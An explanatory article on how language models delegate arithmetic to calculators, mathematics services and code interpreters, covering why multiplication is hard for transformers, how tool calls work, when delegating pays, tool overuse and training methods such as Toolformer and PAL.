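# Handing arithmetic to external tools: how language models use calculators and what it costs

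## How a language model hands a calculation to a calculator

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or short run of digits. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This produces fluent prose but unreliable arithmetic, so developers connect models to ordinary software that calculates. The model writes a request, the software works out the answer, and the model uses the result to finish its reply. This is called tool use or tool calling.

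Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, define a tool as a function in a program that runs outside the model, which the model uses by generating the call and its inputs. A *tool call* is text in a fixed format that the model generates to have such a function run. An *argument* is a value the model passes to the function, such as one of the numbers to multiply. The *harness* is the software around the model that reads the tool call, runs the function and returns the result, so even a correctly formatted call does nothing without one.

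### Why long multiplication is hard to do token by token

Take the question "what is 47,323 times 19,223?" The schoolbook method multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which makes 25 small products, and sorts these into columns for units, tens, hundreds and so on. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the rule for a column compactly. Count the columns from zero at the right, let sₖ be the sum of the small products in column k, and let rₖ₋₁ be the carry from the column before it. Then

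cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10 and rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

where cₖ is the digit to write, rₖ is the carry to pass on, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. In the ten-thousands column of the example, the small products are 3×1, 2×9, 3×2, 7×2 and 4×3, which add up to 53. A carry of 6 from the right makes 59, so the method writes 9 and carries 5.

The leftmost column contains only one product, 4×1. The answer, 909,690,029, begins with a 9 because a carry of 5 from the columns to the right is added to that 4. A person working on paper reaches this digit last, but a model writes numbers from left to right, so it has to produce the 9 first. Rough estimation does not always help. For example, 47 times 19 is 893, but rounding to 50 times 20 gives 1,000, which starts with the wrong digit. A model can write out its working before the answer, though each extra line is another chance for error. If it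 answers directly, it has to account for all the columns internally before it writes the first digit.

Some evidence suggests that models don't work out a whole sum before they start writing it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes experiments in which models added several numbers while researchers tried to read the digits of the coming answer from the models' internal states. While Mistral and Gemma were writing the hundreds digit, the researchers could recover the units digit less than 24% of the time. They recovered the tens digit notably more often, and they conjecture that these models look about one digit ahead.

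Reversing the order of the digits does not by itself solve the problem. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on products of two four-digit numbers, with the lowest digit first. Accuracy stayed below 1%, and a network with six times as many layers did no better. The small network learned the three lowest digits and the highest digit of the product, but not the four in between. Bai and colleagues attribute this to long-range dependencies, since a digit of the product can depend on every product of two single digits in its own column and in all the columns to its right.

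Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes that diagnosis. Each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring digits, and Wei attributes the long-range dependency to writing the problem as a single line of symbols and giving it to a transformer. Wei laid the small products out on a two-dimensional grid and trained a network with 321 adjustable numbers on inputs of two to six binary digits. The network then multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 binary digits. Transformers given the same grid failed beyond the lengths they had trained on. Both accounts have much the same practical consequence for a chatbot, because it is a transformer and writes its answers in a line.

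A language model's wrong answers tend to look right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, none larger than three digits by four, and allowed no tools. The best model got 60.8% right. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. In the running example, a 1.1% error would be about ten million, which few readers would notice in a nine-digit number.

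Those are small models, but larger models also make arithmetic mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Some of the errors come from how a model reads a number. GPT-5 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so it reads 47323 as 473 and 23, and Bie and colleagues found that it added more accurately when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Of the systems compared, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with a tool for running code kept its accuracy.

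### One calculation from question to answer

Suppose a developer writes a function called `multiply` that returns the product of two numbers, `a` and `b`. The steps below use the message format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models. Other companies' formats differ in detail.

1. The harness sends the model the user's question together with a description of the tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
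2. The model generates tokens in the usual way, and this time the tokens form a tool call: `{"name": "multiply", "input": {"a": 47323, "b": 19223}}`. The call also carries an identifier, so that the harness can match the result to it later.
3. Generation stops. The harness reads the name and the arguments and runs the function. An ordinary processor multiplies the two numbers and returns 909690029.
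4. The harness sends the model a new request. It contains the original question, the model's own tool call and the result, with the identifier from step 2.
5. The model continues from this longer text, which now includes the product, and writes: "47,323 times 19,223 is 909,690,029."

The multiplication happens entirely in step 3, where the model plays no part. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The programmer Ronacher (2026) adds in *Better Models* that a tool call is text in a format the model has seen many times in training, and that it becomes an action only because other software interprets it as one.

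The calculator's product is exact for the numbers it receives, but the final answer can still be wrong. The model generates those numbers digit by digit in step 2 and the digits of the final sentence in step 5, and it can make a mistake in either step. It can also go wrong earlier, by starting to write an answer instead of a tool call. Bie and colleagues found that when Gemini with code execution still got a sum wrong, it had either not used the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

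A *round trip* is one full cycle in which the model stops, the tool runs and the model resumes with the result. The harness repeats the cycle for as long as the model keeps ending its output with a tool call, and a single output may contain several calls. If a function fails, the harness can send back a message marked as an error instead of a result, and the model continues from that. If the call itself was faulty, for example because an argument was missing, Anthropic says that Claude will retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

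The same cycle can take place within a sentence instead of through separate messages, as in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023). To report that 400 out of 1,400 participants passed a test, for example, the model writes `Calculator(400 / 1400)` where the percentage belongs. The software interrupts the model, runs the division and inserts 0.29, and the model continues the sentence with "29%".

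### Calculators, mathematics services and code interpreters

The tools that do the arithmetic vary a good deal in what the model has to write and in what can come back.

The simplest tool is a calculator with one function. It may take two numbers, as `multiply` does, or a short formula such as `47323 * 19223`. The model has little to write, and the developer can easily check it. But the tool can do only what its developer built in. The calculator of Schick and colleagues handled the four basic operations and rounded every result to two decimal places, so it returned 0.29 for 400 divided by 1,400. Such rounding could make an interest rate badly wrong, though it doesn't affect products of whole numbers.

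A hosted mathematics service runs on another company's computers and answers requests over the internet. The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram announced one in February 2026 in *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems*. It gives a model access to the algorithms and data of the Wolfram Language through a web interface, using MCP, a protocol for connecting models to outside tools that many chatbots already support. It covers far more than a calculator does, including facts about the world. Because the software runs elsewhere, the developer has nothing to install, but each question leaves the developer's own system. His company also offers a version that connects to its programs on the user's machine and one that an organisation deploys and controls itself.

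A code interpreter runs a program that the model writes, usually in Python, and returns the program's output. For the running example, the whole program could be `print(47323 * 19223)`. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* runs each program in a container, a virtual machine sealed off from other systems. The container has one gigabyte of memory unless the developer pays for more, and it expires after 20 minutes without use, along with any data in it. One of OpenAI's sample requests is to multiply 4 by 3.82, take the square root of the result, and then take the square root of that. A program can do this in three lines and return about 1.977, whereas a model with a one-function calculator would need a separate call for each step. However, the model has to write a correct program, which leaves more room for error than supplying a pair of numbers.

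Any of these can be a *hosted tool*, which runs on another company's servers, or a *local tool*, which runs on the user's or developer's own machine. Anthropic, for example, runs its code-execution tool on its own servers, and the whole cycle of call and result happens there before the developer receives a reply. A function like `multiply` is run by the developer's own harness.

### Where the practice came from

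The main ideas appeared within about a year. In May 2022, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), from AI21 Labs, proposed a design in which a router sends each question to a module such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. For arithmetic, the language model only had to extract the right arguments from the question. The paper predicted that larger models would get better at arithmetic but would not match the reliability of a 1970s Hewlett-Packard calculator. That November, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had a model write its reasoning as a Python program, which an interpreter ran to get the answer. The researchers had compared a model's reasoning in words on 25 school word problems, each in a version with small numbers and one with large numbers. In 16 of them the model wrote nearly the same steps both times, which suggested that arithmetic was the main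 weakness. In February 2023, *Toolformer* presented a model that learned from its own trial calls where a tool would help. Wolfram's company released a plugin for ChatGPT that March, and tool calling has since become a standard part of commercial models. Anthropic says Claude uses certain tools more reliably than custom equivalents because it was trained on thousands of successful examples of their formats.

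### A 100% success rate and five drawbacks

In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) gave a language model a fixed list of external APIs, which are interfaces through which one program can call another, and had it pass multiplications to them. They write that the method works for simple algorithmic tasks, "often achieving a 100% success rate", but that the model has difficulty with *nested calls*, in which one call takes the result of an earlier call as an argument. They add that the system depends on outside services, has to wait for them to respond, and sends them data that may be private. The model also does not learn to carry out the procedure itself, so it cannot go beyond the tools on its list.

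Ben Slama and Armetta do not report how many multiplications they tried in this test, how long the numbers were, which services did the calculations or how many seconds each call took. All the figures in their paper come from a separate experiment, in which they trained a model to multiply unaided. They write that the method "often" reached 100%, but not how frequently it fell short or why. The calculator is unlikely to have caused the failures. The errors that Bie and colleagues recorded suggest that likelier causes are calls the model never made and results it copied incorrectly.

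Some of these drawbacks may apply less widely than the list implies. Dependence on a service and the exposure of data come from using an external API, and a calculator running inside the harness on the developer's own machine has neither problem. Delay would shrink there too, though the model would still have to stop and resume. Trouble with nested calls may depend on whether the tool accepts one operation at a time or a whole program. The objection about learning, however, holds for every kind of tool. Running a calculator changes nothing inside the model, so the model will be no better at multiplication when the tool is missing.

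## Deciding which calculations to delegate

A calculator gets the arithmetic right, but every call costs time and money, and the model can still ask for the wrong calculation. Delegating pays only when it raises the chance of a correct answer by enough to cover that cost. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, write the condition as an inequality:

P(tool) − P(unaided) > (λ / R) × (C(tool) − C(unaided))

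P(tool) and P(unaided) are the chances that the final answer is correct with and without the tool. R is the value of a correct answer. C is the resource use of each route, which a developer might count in seconds, tokens or calls, and λ sets how heavily that use weighs against a correct answer.

Even with a perfect calculator, a model can get an answer wrong by choosing the wrong operation or by miscopying the numbers or the result. If it avoids these mistakes 99% of the time, a call adds 39 percentage points of accuracy on a calculation that the model gets right 60% of the time on its own. On one that it gets right 99.5% of the time, a call slightly lowers accuracy, even before counting the cost. The decision therefore depends mostly on *unaided accuracy*, which is how often the model answers correctly without a tool.

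### What models get right without a tool

Most models can safely do short additions without a calculator. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters, got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions and subtractions right.

Long additions are less safe. At 20 digits, most of the models that Bie and colleagues tested made mistakes at a noticeable rate. They often shifted one number a few places against the other, or made a carrying error in a column that adds up to 9 or 10, where a difference of one decides whether to carry. The carrying errors are roughly independent, so if each such column goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding two random 100-digit numbers produces about 19 such columns, so an error rate of only 1% per column would make about one sum in six wrong.

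Multiplication becomes unreliable with much shorter numbers. Gemma-4-E2B, one of the small models Bolton and colleagues tested, got 40% of answers right when multiplying two-digit numbers, 2.6% with three-digit numbers, and 0.8% when one number had three digits and the other four. Accuracy also fell as more columns needed a carry, so 40 × 22 is easier than 99 × 55.

Larger models can multiply longer numbers before they fail. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any reasoning, but even the leading models fail at five-digit ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), however, leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four and all models failed at 15. The results may differ because the models could write down different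 amounts of working.

Written working certainly matters. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave eight leading models 500 problems per operation, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits, and told them not to use tools. Where a model's settings allowed it, they ran it once with a long reasoning phase and once with little or none. These are the results for GPT-5, where an answer counts as correct only if it matches to 15 significant digits:

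| Operation | Correct, long reasoning | Tokens per problem | Correct, minimal reasoning | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 98.4% | 3,779 | 76.6% | 21 |
| Multiplication | 97.8% | 8,749 | 14.2% | 21 |
| Division | 91.4% | 16,165 | 6.6% | 22 |
| Mean of a short list | 73.8% | 3,613 | 33.2% | 20 |
| Powers and roots | 46.8% | 28,086 | 2.4% | 21 |
| Standard deviation | 34.4% | 19,709 | 3.8% | 21 |

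GPT-5 could multiply long numbers almost perfectly, but it wrote several pages of text for each product. Other models wrote about as much and were less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 11,901 tokens per multiplication and got 42.2% right. Kreitner and colleagues could not rule out that the commercial models used hidden tools, so they treat the scores as upper limits.

Older findings are mostly of historical interest because the models tested were much weaker than today's. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, covers work from 2023 and 2024 in which accuracy dropped quickly as numbers grew, especially in multiplication, where the middle digits of a product were the hardest to get right. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-style models calculated more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text. The 2025 figures in the table will also become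 outdated, so developers need to measure the model they are using, by operation and by number of digits.

### Do tools help with school problems?

In a word problem the model also has to work out what to calculate, and a calculator does not help with that. Zeng and colleagues studied this with GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems with 1,319 test questions. Each model first answered every question eight times without a tool. Questions it got right at least half the time counted as easy for that model, and the rest counted as hard. The model then answered every question eight more times with a Python interpreter that it could use or ignore.

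When the tool was available, the average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on the easy part and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the hard part. The models called the tool almost equally often in both, 0.53 times per easy question and 0.58 times per hard one. Taken at face value, these results mean that the tool hurts accuracy where the models are already good and helps where they are weak, but the models do not call it selectively.

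However, the design exaggerates both changes, because the eight answers used to sort the questions into parts also supply the no-tool score, and the paper mentions no fresh set of answers. If a model gets a question right exactly half the time, it will answer correctly at least four times out of eight in 64% of cases. The question then lands in the easy part, with an average score of 61%. In the remaining cases it lands in the hard part, with an average score of 31%. If the model answers again with a tool that has no effect, both groups average 50%, so the easy part appears to lose 11 points and the hard part appears to gain 19. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

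Putting the two parts back together removes the bias, because luck no longer decides which questions count. Zeng and colleagues report how many questions fell into each part, which is enough to work out the overall scores:

| Model | Questions in the hard part | Overall, no tool | Overall, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 196 | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 959 | 36.4% | 69.7% |
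| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 | 96.3% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 182 | 85.5% | 76.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 114 | 89.2% | 87.2% |

Five of the six models still lose between 2 and 10 points, so the harm is real. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, whose results look wrong. It scored 36% unaided on school problems, while every other model scored at least 85%, so a fault in running or scoring its test seems more likely than a weakness in the model. Leaving out Haiku 4.5 makes the fall on the easy part larger, from 97.6% to 89.1%.

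Zeng and colleagues also made a cleaner comparison of easy and hard questions. They added 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and collected 1,024 unaided answers to each question. They then grouped the questions by the share of those answers that were correct, and ran the tool trials separately. The standard error of each share is at most 1.6 percentage points, so chance had little effect on the grouping. The tool helped Gemini 3 most on questions that it got right 10% to 30% of the time unaided, and Qwen3-8B most between 20% and 40%. Above about 80%, it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy. Three weaker models did worse with the tool at every level of difficulty.

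In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues ran eight systems with and without tools on 500 questions from each of three mathematics sets. With tools, average accuracy fell by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 2.4 on the harder MATH set and 0.6 on Omni-MATH, which consists of olympiad problems. For GSM8K and Omni-MATH, they had kept the questions on which a small model, Qwen3-4B, scored worst. That selection cannot explain the falls, because the scores with and without tools both come from new runs. Much of the GSM8K fall came from SearchR1, a system trained to use a search engine, which lost 14.2 points. The other seven systems lost 1.8 on average.

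On MATH and Omni-MATH, the models wrote less on average when they could run code, and Li and colleagues suggest that a few lines of Python replaced long written calculations. A developer who pays by the token might accept a slightly lower score in exchange for shorter output. Li and colleagues also conclude that code helps only if the model has first turned the problem into the right procedure, which would explain why exact arithmetic adds so little on these questions.

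Merely offering a model a tool can change its answers. GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points on Omni-MATH when it was offered tools, although it called one only about once in 80 questions across all that benchmark's sets. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, with and without a related tool that could not answer them. For example, they offered a unit converter with a question about how many metres there are in a kilometre. Accuracy fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

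The accuracy lost when an unneeded tool was available varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, even though it called the tool in fewer than one trial in twelve. It could identify an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B lost about one point, and Grok 4.1 Fast answered every question correctly with the tool present. A one-sentence system instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%, and the largest gain for any model was 45.6 points. The instruction also made models call the tool somewhat less on questions that needed it.

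These questions were outside the tool's function, so they don't measure how having a calculator available affects a model's answers to easy sums. They do show that P(tool) in the inequality covers every question the model answers while the tool is available, including those where the model never calls it.

### Tool overuse and its remedies

*Tool overuse* means calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly without it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for it with 18 kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. The easy calculator tasks are sums like 20 + 20, the medium ones are like (810 × 87) − 85 + 178, and the hard ones use numbers in the billions and trillions. Across all 18 kinds, six open models without tools solved 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones. With tools available and no instruction about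 using them, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

Zeng and colleagues give two causes. One is a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that models misjudge what they can already do. In the test with 1,024 answers, the number of calls hardly changed as unaided accuracy rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per question on problems it got right over 90% of the time, and often made no call on problems it almost never got right.

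To correct this, they collected many answers to each GSM8K training question and paired correct ones that used at most one call with ones that used many. They then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to prefer the answers with fewer calls. Calls fell by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, which had far more unnecessary calls to remove because its earlier training had taught it to use Python heavily. Its accuracy with tools rose by about 3 points. In Qwen3-8B, calls fell by 22.7% and accuracy rose by about 1 point.

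The other cause is how developers train models to use tools. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, λ in the inequality is zero, and so is the right-hand side. Any gain, however small, then justifies another call. Under such training, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8.

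Zeng and colleagues kept the score of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but subtracted 0.05 from a correct answer for each call. Under this rule, making one call raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 2.6% in relative terms, for example from 90% to above 92.3%. They capped calls at 16, so a correct answer always scored at least 0.2, well above a wrong one. Calls fell by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in the 32-billion-parameter one, while average accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less.

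Both remedies require retraining, which a developer who rents a model over the internet cannot do. Such a developer can write instructions, but these work poorly. Sun and colleagues found that telling a model to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling it that tools were expensive reduced calls, including ones the model needed. Cutting one call per task lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to reason about whether a tool was necessary, it described calls without making them, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

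A model's internal state gives a better signal of whether it needs a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this state just before the model begins to reply, using 900 tasks labelled by whether the model could solve them unaided. Given one task that needs a tool and one that doesn't, the classifier ranks them correctly 89% to 96% of the time. Their software then starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. Calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7%, while the best instructions with a similar accuracy loss cut calls by 4.2%. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than average, losing 9.8 points of accuracy. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, which rented models do not normally provide.

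### 17 times 6, an invoice and two 12-digit numbers

For 17 × 6, the model should answer 102 directly. Sun and colleagues class products of numbers this small as easy, and most models get over 90% of much longer three-digit multiplications right without intermediate steps. Calling a calculator could raise accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point at most, and it would add a round trip. A very small model might be an exception, which is another reason to measure accuracy.

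An invoice is harder to judge because each step is easy. The total for 12 items at 38.50, 7 at 119.95 and 3 at 1,249.00, plus 20% tax, takes seven operations: three multiplications, two additions, the tax, and a final addition. If the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right only 93% of the time. A wrong invoice can also be expensive to correct, so R is large and even a modest gain in accuracy justifies a call. The model should delegate the whole formula at once, as `(12*38.50 + 7*119.95 + 3*1249.00) * 1.2`, which returns 6,058.38. A calculator that accepts one operation at a time would need seven calls, four of which depend on earlier results. Both versions would give the wrong total if the tax did not apply to one of the items.

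Multiplying two 12-digit numbers, such as 482,915,037,264 × 739,208,451,683, is a clear case for using the tool. The schoolbook method needs 144 single-digit products. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right on a mixture of problems that included many shorter numbers than these. With long reasoning it got 97.8% right but used 8,749 tokens on average, whereas a tool call needs little more than the 24 digits of the two numbers. Unless the tool is slow or expensive, delegating therefore also costs less, which makes the right-hand side of the inequality negative. The call is then the better choice even for a model that would multiply perfectly if it wrote out all its working.

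## Getting the model to write the right call

A calculator that never makes a mistake still returns a wrong answer when the model passes it the wrong numbers. Karpas and colleagues observed that every error in their system came from a wrong operation or wrong numbers, because a calculator did the arithmetic and its output was the answer. Most chatbots can also fail before the call, by not making one, and after it, by miscopying the result. For a question that needs one calculation, the possibilities combine as

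P(tool) = c × a × k + (1 − c) × u

where c is the chance that the model makes a call, a is the chance that the call has the right operation and numbers, and k is the chance that the model copies the result correctly. The last term covers the questions on which it makes no call, and u is its unaided accuracy on those.

Suppose a model calls the calculator on 95% of questions, chooses the right operations and numbers in 96% of those calls, and copies the result correctly 98% of the time. If it also gets 60% of the remaining questions right without the calculator, its overall accuracy is 92.4%, with 89.4 points from the calls and 3 from the other questions. Calling the calculator every time would raise accuracy to 94.1%. If the model instead kept the same call rate, perfect copying would raise accuracy to 94.2%, while always choosing the right operations and numbers would raise it to 96.1%.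 Mistakes in the call are also hard to notice. A model that swaps two digits and asks for 47,332 × 19,223 instead of 47,323 × 19,223 gets back 909,863,036, which is only about 0.02% too high.

Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways to raise these chances. The scores from 2022 and 2023 are out of date because the models were far weaker than today's, but the methods show how a model can learn to write calls.

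### Picking the numbers out of a sentence

Karpas and colleagues used a light form of fine-tuning on J1-large, a model with 7 billion parameters. They left the model unchanged and trained only ten "prompt tokens" placed before every question. The training questions, such as "How much is 5 plus 3?", came from templates, and the model had to turn each one into a calculation. Every test question needed a call and the model did not copy the result back, so the scores measure almost only *a*.

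The length of the numbers hardly mattered, because copying a long number into a calculator call is much easier than adding it to another. After training on 40 problems with one-digit numbers, the model got every addition right at every length up to nine digits. It also got every multiplication right except at six digits, where it scored 98%. Without a calculator, GPT-3 solved 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones.

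Changes in wording caused more trouble. A model trained only on digits got 15.6% right when the numbers in the test questions were written as words, as in "twenty seven plus thirteen". Training on words worked better, with 98.7% right on digits. A model trained on "How much is x plus y?" and its counterparts for the other operations handled most other phrasings almost perfectly. Its weakest result was 72.7%, on divisions of the form "The ratio of x and y is". The standard deviation between training runs for that result was 46.5 points, which would fit two runs that nearly always succeeded and one that nearly always failed.

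The model had mixed results on operations it had not been trained on. After training on addition alone, it got 96% of subtractions and 97% of multiplications right, but only 48% of divisions. After training on division alone, it got 23% of multiplications right. Karpas and colleagues also trained the model on single operations and tested it on pairs. It scored above 90% on 11 of the 16 combinations, but got only 1% right when a question asked for a sum and then a product, as in "the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8".

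Putting ten examples in the prompt worked as well as this training when only the length of the numbers changed. But on nine-digit numbers written as words, the model got nothing right with the examples in the prompt and 98% right after training. On additions phrased as "The sum of x and y is", it got 22% right with the examples and 99% after training.

Developers today rarely need to train a model for this, because commercial models are already trained on many kinds of tool call. The variations are still good tests for a new calculator tool: numbers written as words, unfinished sentences, and questions that name the operations in a different order from the one needed to solve them.

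### Toolformer: keep a call only if it helps

Templates teach a model to write calls but not to decide when one would be useful. Schick and colleagues tried to teach both from ordinary web text, without people marking where the calls should go. They worked with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. They showed the model a few examples of calls and had it propose calls at various places in web pages. For the calculator, they used only pages with at least three numbers.
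2. Software ran every proposed call.
3. A filter discarded the calls whose results did not help the model predict the text that followed.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the same pages with the surviving calls inserted.

The filter relies on a measure of how badly the model predicts the text from position i onward:

Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁), summed over j ≥ i

Here xⱼ is the j-th token of the page, p is the probability the model gives it, and z is any extra text placed in front. The weights w add up to 1 and fall to zero after five tokens, so a result counts only if the page uses it almost at once. L⁺ is the value with the call and its result in front. L⁻ is the smaller of two values, one with no call and one with the call but no result. The filter keeps a call if

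L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. Taking the smaller value for L⁻ means that a call earns nothing if the wording of the request alone makes the next words easier to guess.

A page about Venus compares a temperature of 735 K with 499 K and gives the ratio as 1.47. The call `Calculator(735 / 499)` returns 1.47 and scores 1.59. If the score uses natural logarithms, the result made the next few tokens about 4.9 times as likely on average. Another page reports that 85 patients, or 23%, reached a hospital ward alive, and then that 65% of them had a heart condition. The proposed call divides 85 by 23 and scores −0.02, because the result, 3.70, is unrelated to the 65%.

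Only 3,680 calculator examples from more than a million pages passed the filter at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0. The filter also measures whether a result matches the page, not whether the call makes sense. It gave a score of 0.92 to a pointless search for "Fast train success", and it would likewise tend to reject a correct calculation if the writer of the page had got the sum wrong.

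On three sets of school word problems, ASDiv, SVAMP and MAWPS, GPT-J scored between 5% and 10% without tools. After the training it scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0%, and it used the calculator on 97.9% of the questions. It used the calculator this often in large part because the software started a call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens. The software allowed only one call per question. On T-REx, a set of factual statements to complete, the same model made a call 40% of the time when the marker had to be the single most likely token, and 98% of the time under the looser rule. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%, so loosening the rule is an easy way to raise c. It also makes the calls less selective, since under the strict rule the model tended to make them on questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

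The model made calls on nearly every question and got 40.4% of ASDiv answers correct, so a and k together can't have been much above 41%. Part of the cause was the limit of one call per question, which rules out most problems with several steps. Schick and colleagues had sampled each call separately, so their training text contained no examples of one call using another's result.

### Writing a program instead of a call

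A single program can handle several steps. Gao and colleagues prompted Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, with three to six word problems solved in Python. The examples left out the final answers, so the model learned to write the program and leave the result to the interpreter. They ran each program once and took its output as the answer, which removed copying errors.

One of their problems concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a shop. A model reasoning in words calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. As a program, the correct solution is

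```
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

which returns 74. The arithmetic in the 62 was correct, however. The model had subtracted the returned loaves when it should have added them, and a program with a minus sign in the last line would also return 62, without any error message. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that an interpreter faithfully runs a wrong program, so a mistake in translating the problem passes through unchecked.

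Programs help most when the arithmetic is the hard part. On GSM8K, the set of school problems described earlier, Codex got 65.6% right by reasoning in words and 72.0% with programs. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random whole number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with words and 61.2% with programs. Python handles large numbers as exactly as small ones, so the 11-point drop with programs must come from errors in the programs Codex wrote or from questions that no longer made sense with the new numbers.

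When Codex wrote 40 programs for each GSM8K question, taking the most common result raised the score from 72.0% to 80.4%. Reasoning in words gained more from the same method and reached 78.0%. Much of the advantage of programs on problems with easy numbers therefore disappears for a developer who can afford 40 attempts per question.

### Learning from worked examples

Training a model on many correct examples is an alternative to filtering. *CALC-X and CALCFORMERS* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) converts seven existing collections of maths problems into one format, with more than 300,000 examples in all. As with Toolformer, the software inserts the calculator's output into the text while the model is writing.

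The conversion was mostly cleaning. The largest collection, Ape210K, has over 200,000 Chinese problems whose solutions are nested formulas. Kadlčík and colleagues machine-translated the questions, split each formula into a chain of single operations, ran the chain, and dropped the example if the result differed from the recorded answer. More than 97% of the examples passed. About 30% of the examples in MathQA, another collection, failed such a check. The team also removed test questions that closely resembled training questions, because a model could have scored well on them from memory. This affected about 60% of Ape210K's original test set.

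Kadlčík and colleagues then trained three small models, of 700 million and 3 billion parameters, once on the original solutions and once on the versions with calculator calls. On average, the calculator roughly doubled the share of correct answers. But on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice problems, two of the three models gained almost nothing. The explanations in AQuA-RAT are free text, and the conversion turned only 1.6 calculations per example into calls. The researchers report that, as a result, the models used the calculator inconsistently on these problems.

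These are the early results on SVAMP and GSM8K. For the scores without a tool, Codex reasoned in words, and the Flan-XL models were trained on the same data with the calls removed.

| Work and model | SVAMP, no tool | SVAMP, with tool | GSM8K, no tool | GSM8K, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schick and colleagues, GPT-J | 5.2% | 29.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Gao and colleagues, Codex | 74.8% | 79.4% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
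| Kadlčík and colleagues, Flan-XL | 24.0% | 46.7% | 24.2% | 39.4% |

Models that were weaker on their own gained more. The scores mean little now, since GPT-5.2 gets about 95% of GSM8K right without any tool. Researchers now use competition problems, and fixed examples are now the first stage of a longer training process.

### Learning from trial and error

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two-stage procedure. The first stage trains the model on examples that contain the model's text, its code and the interpreter's output. Training excludes that output from the loss, so the model learns to write code and respond to results, not to imitate the interpreter. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a real interpreter.

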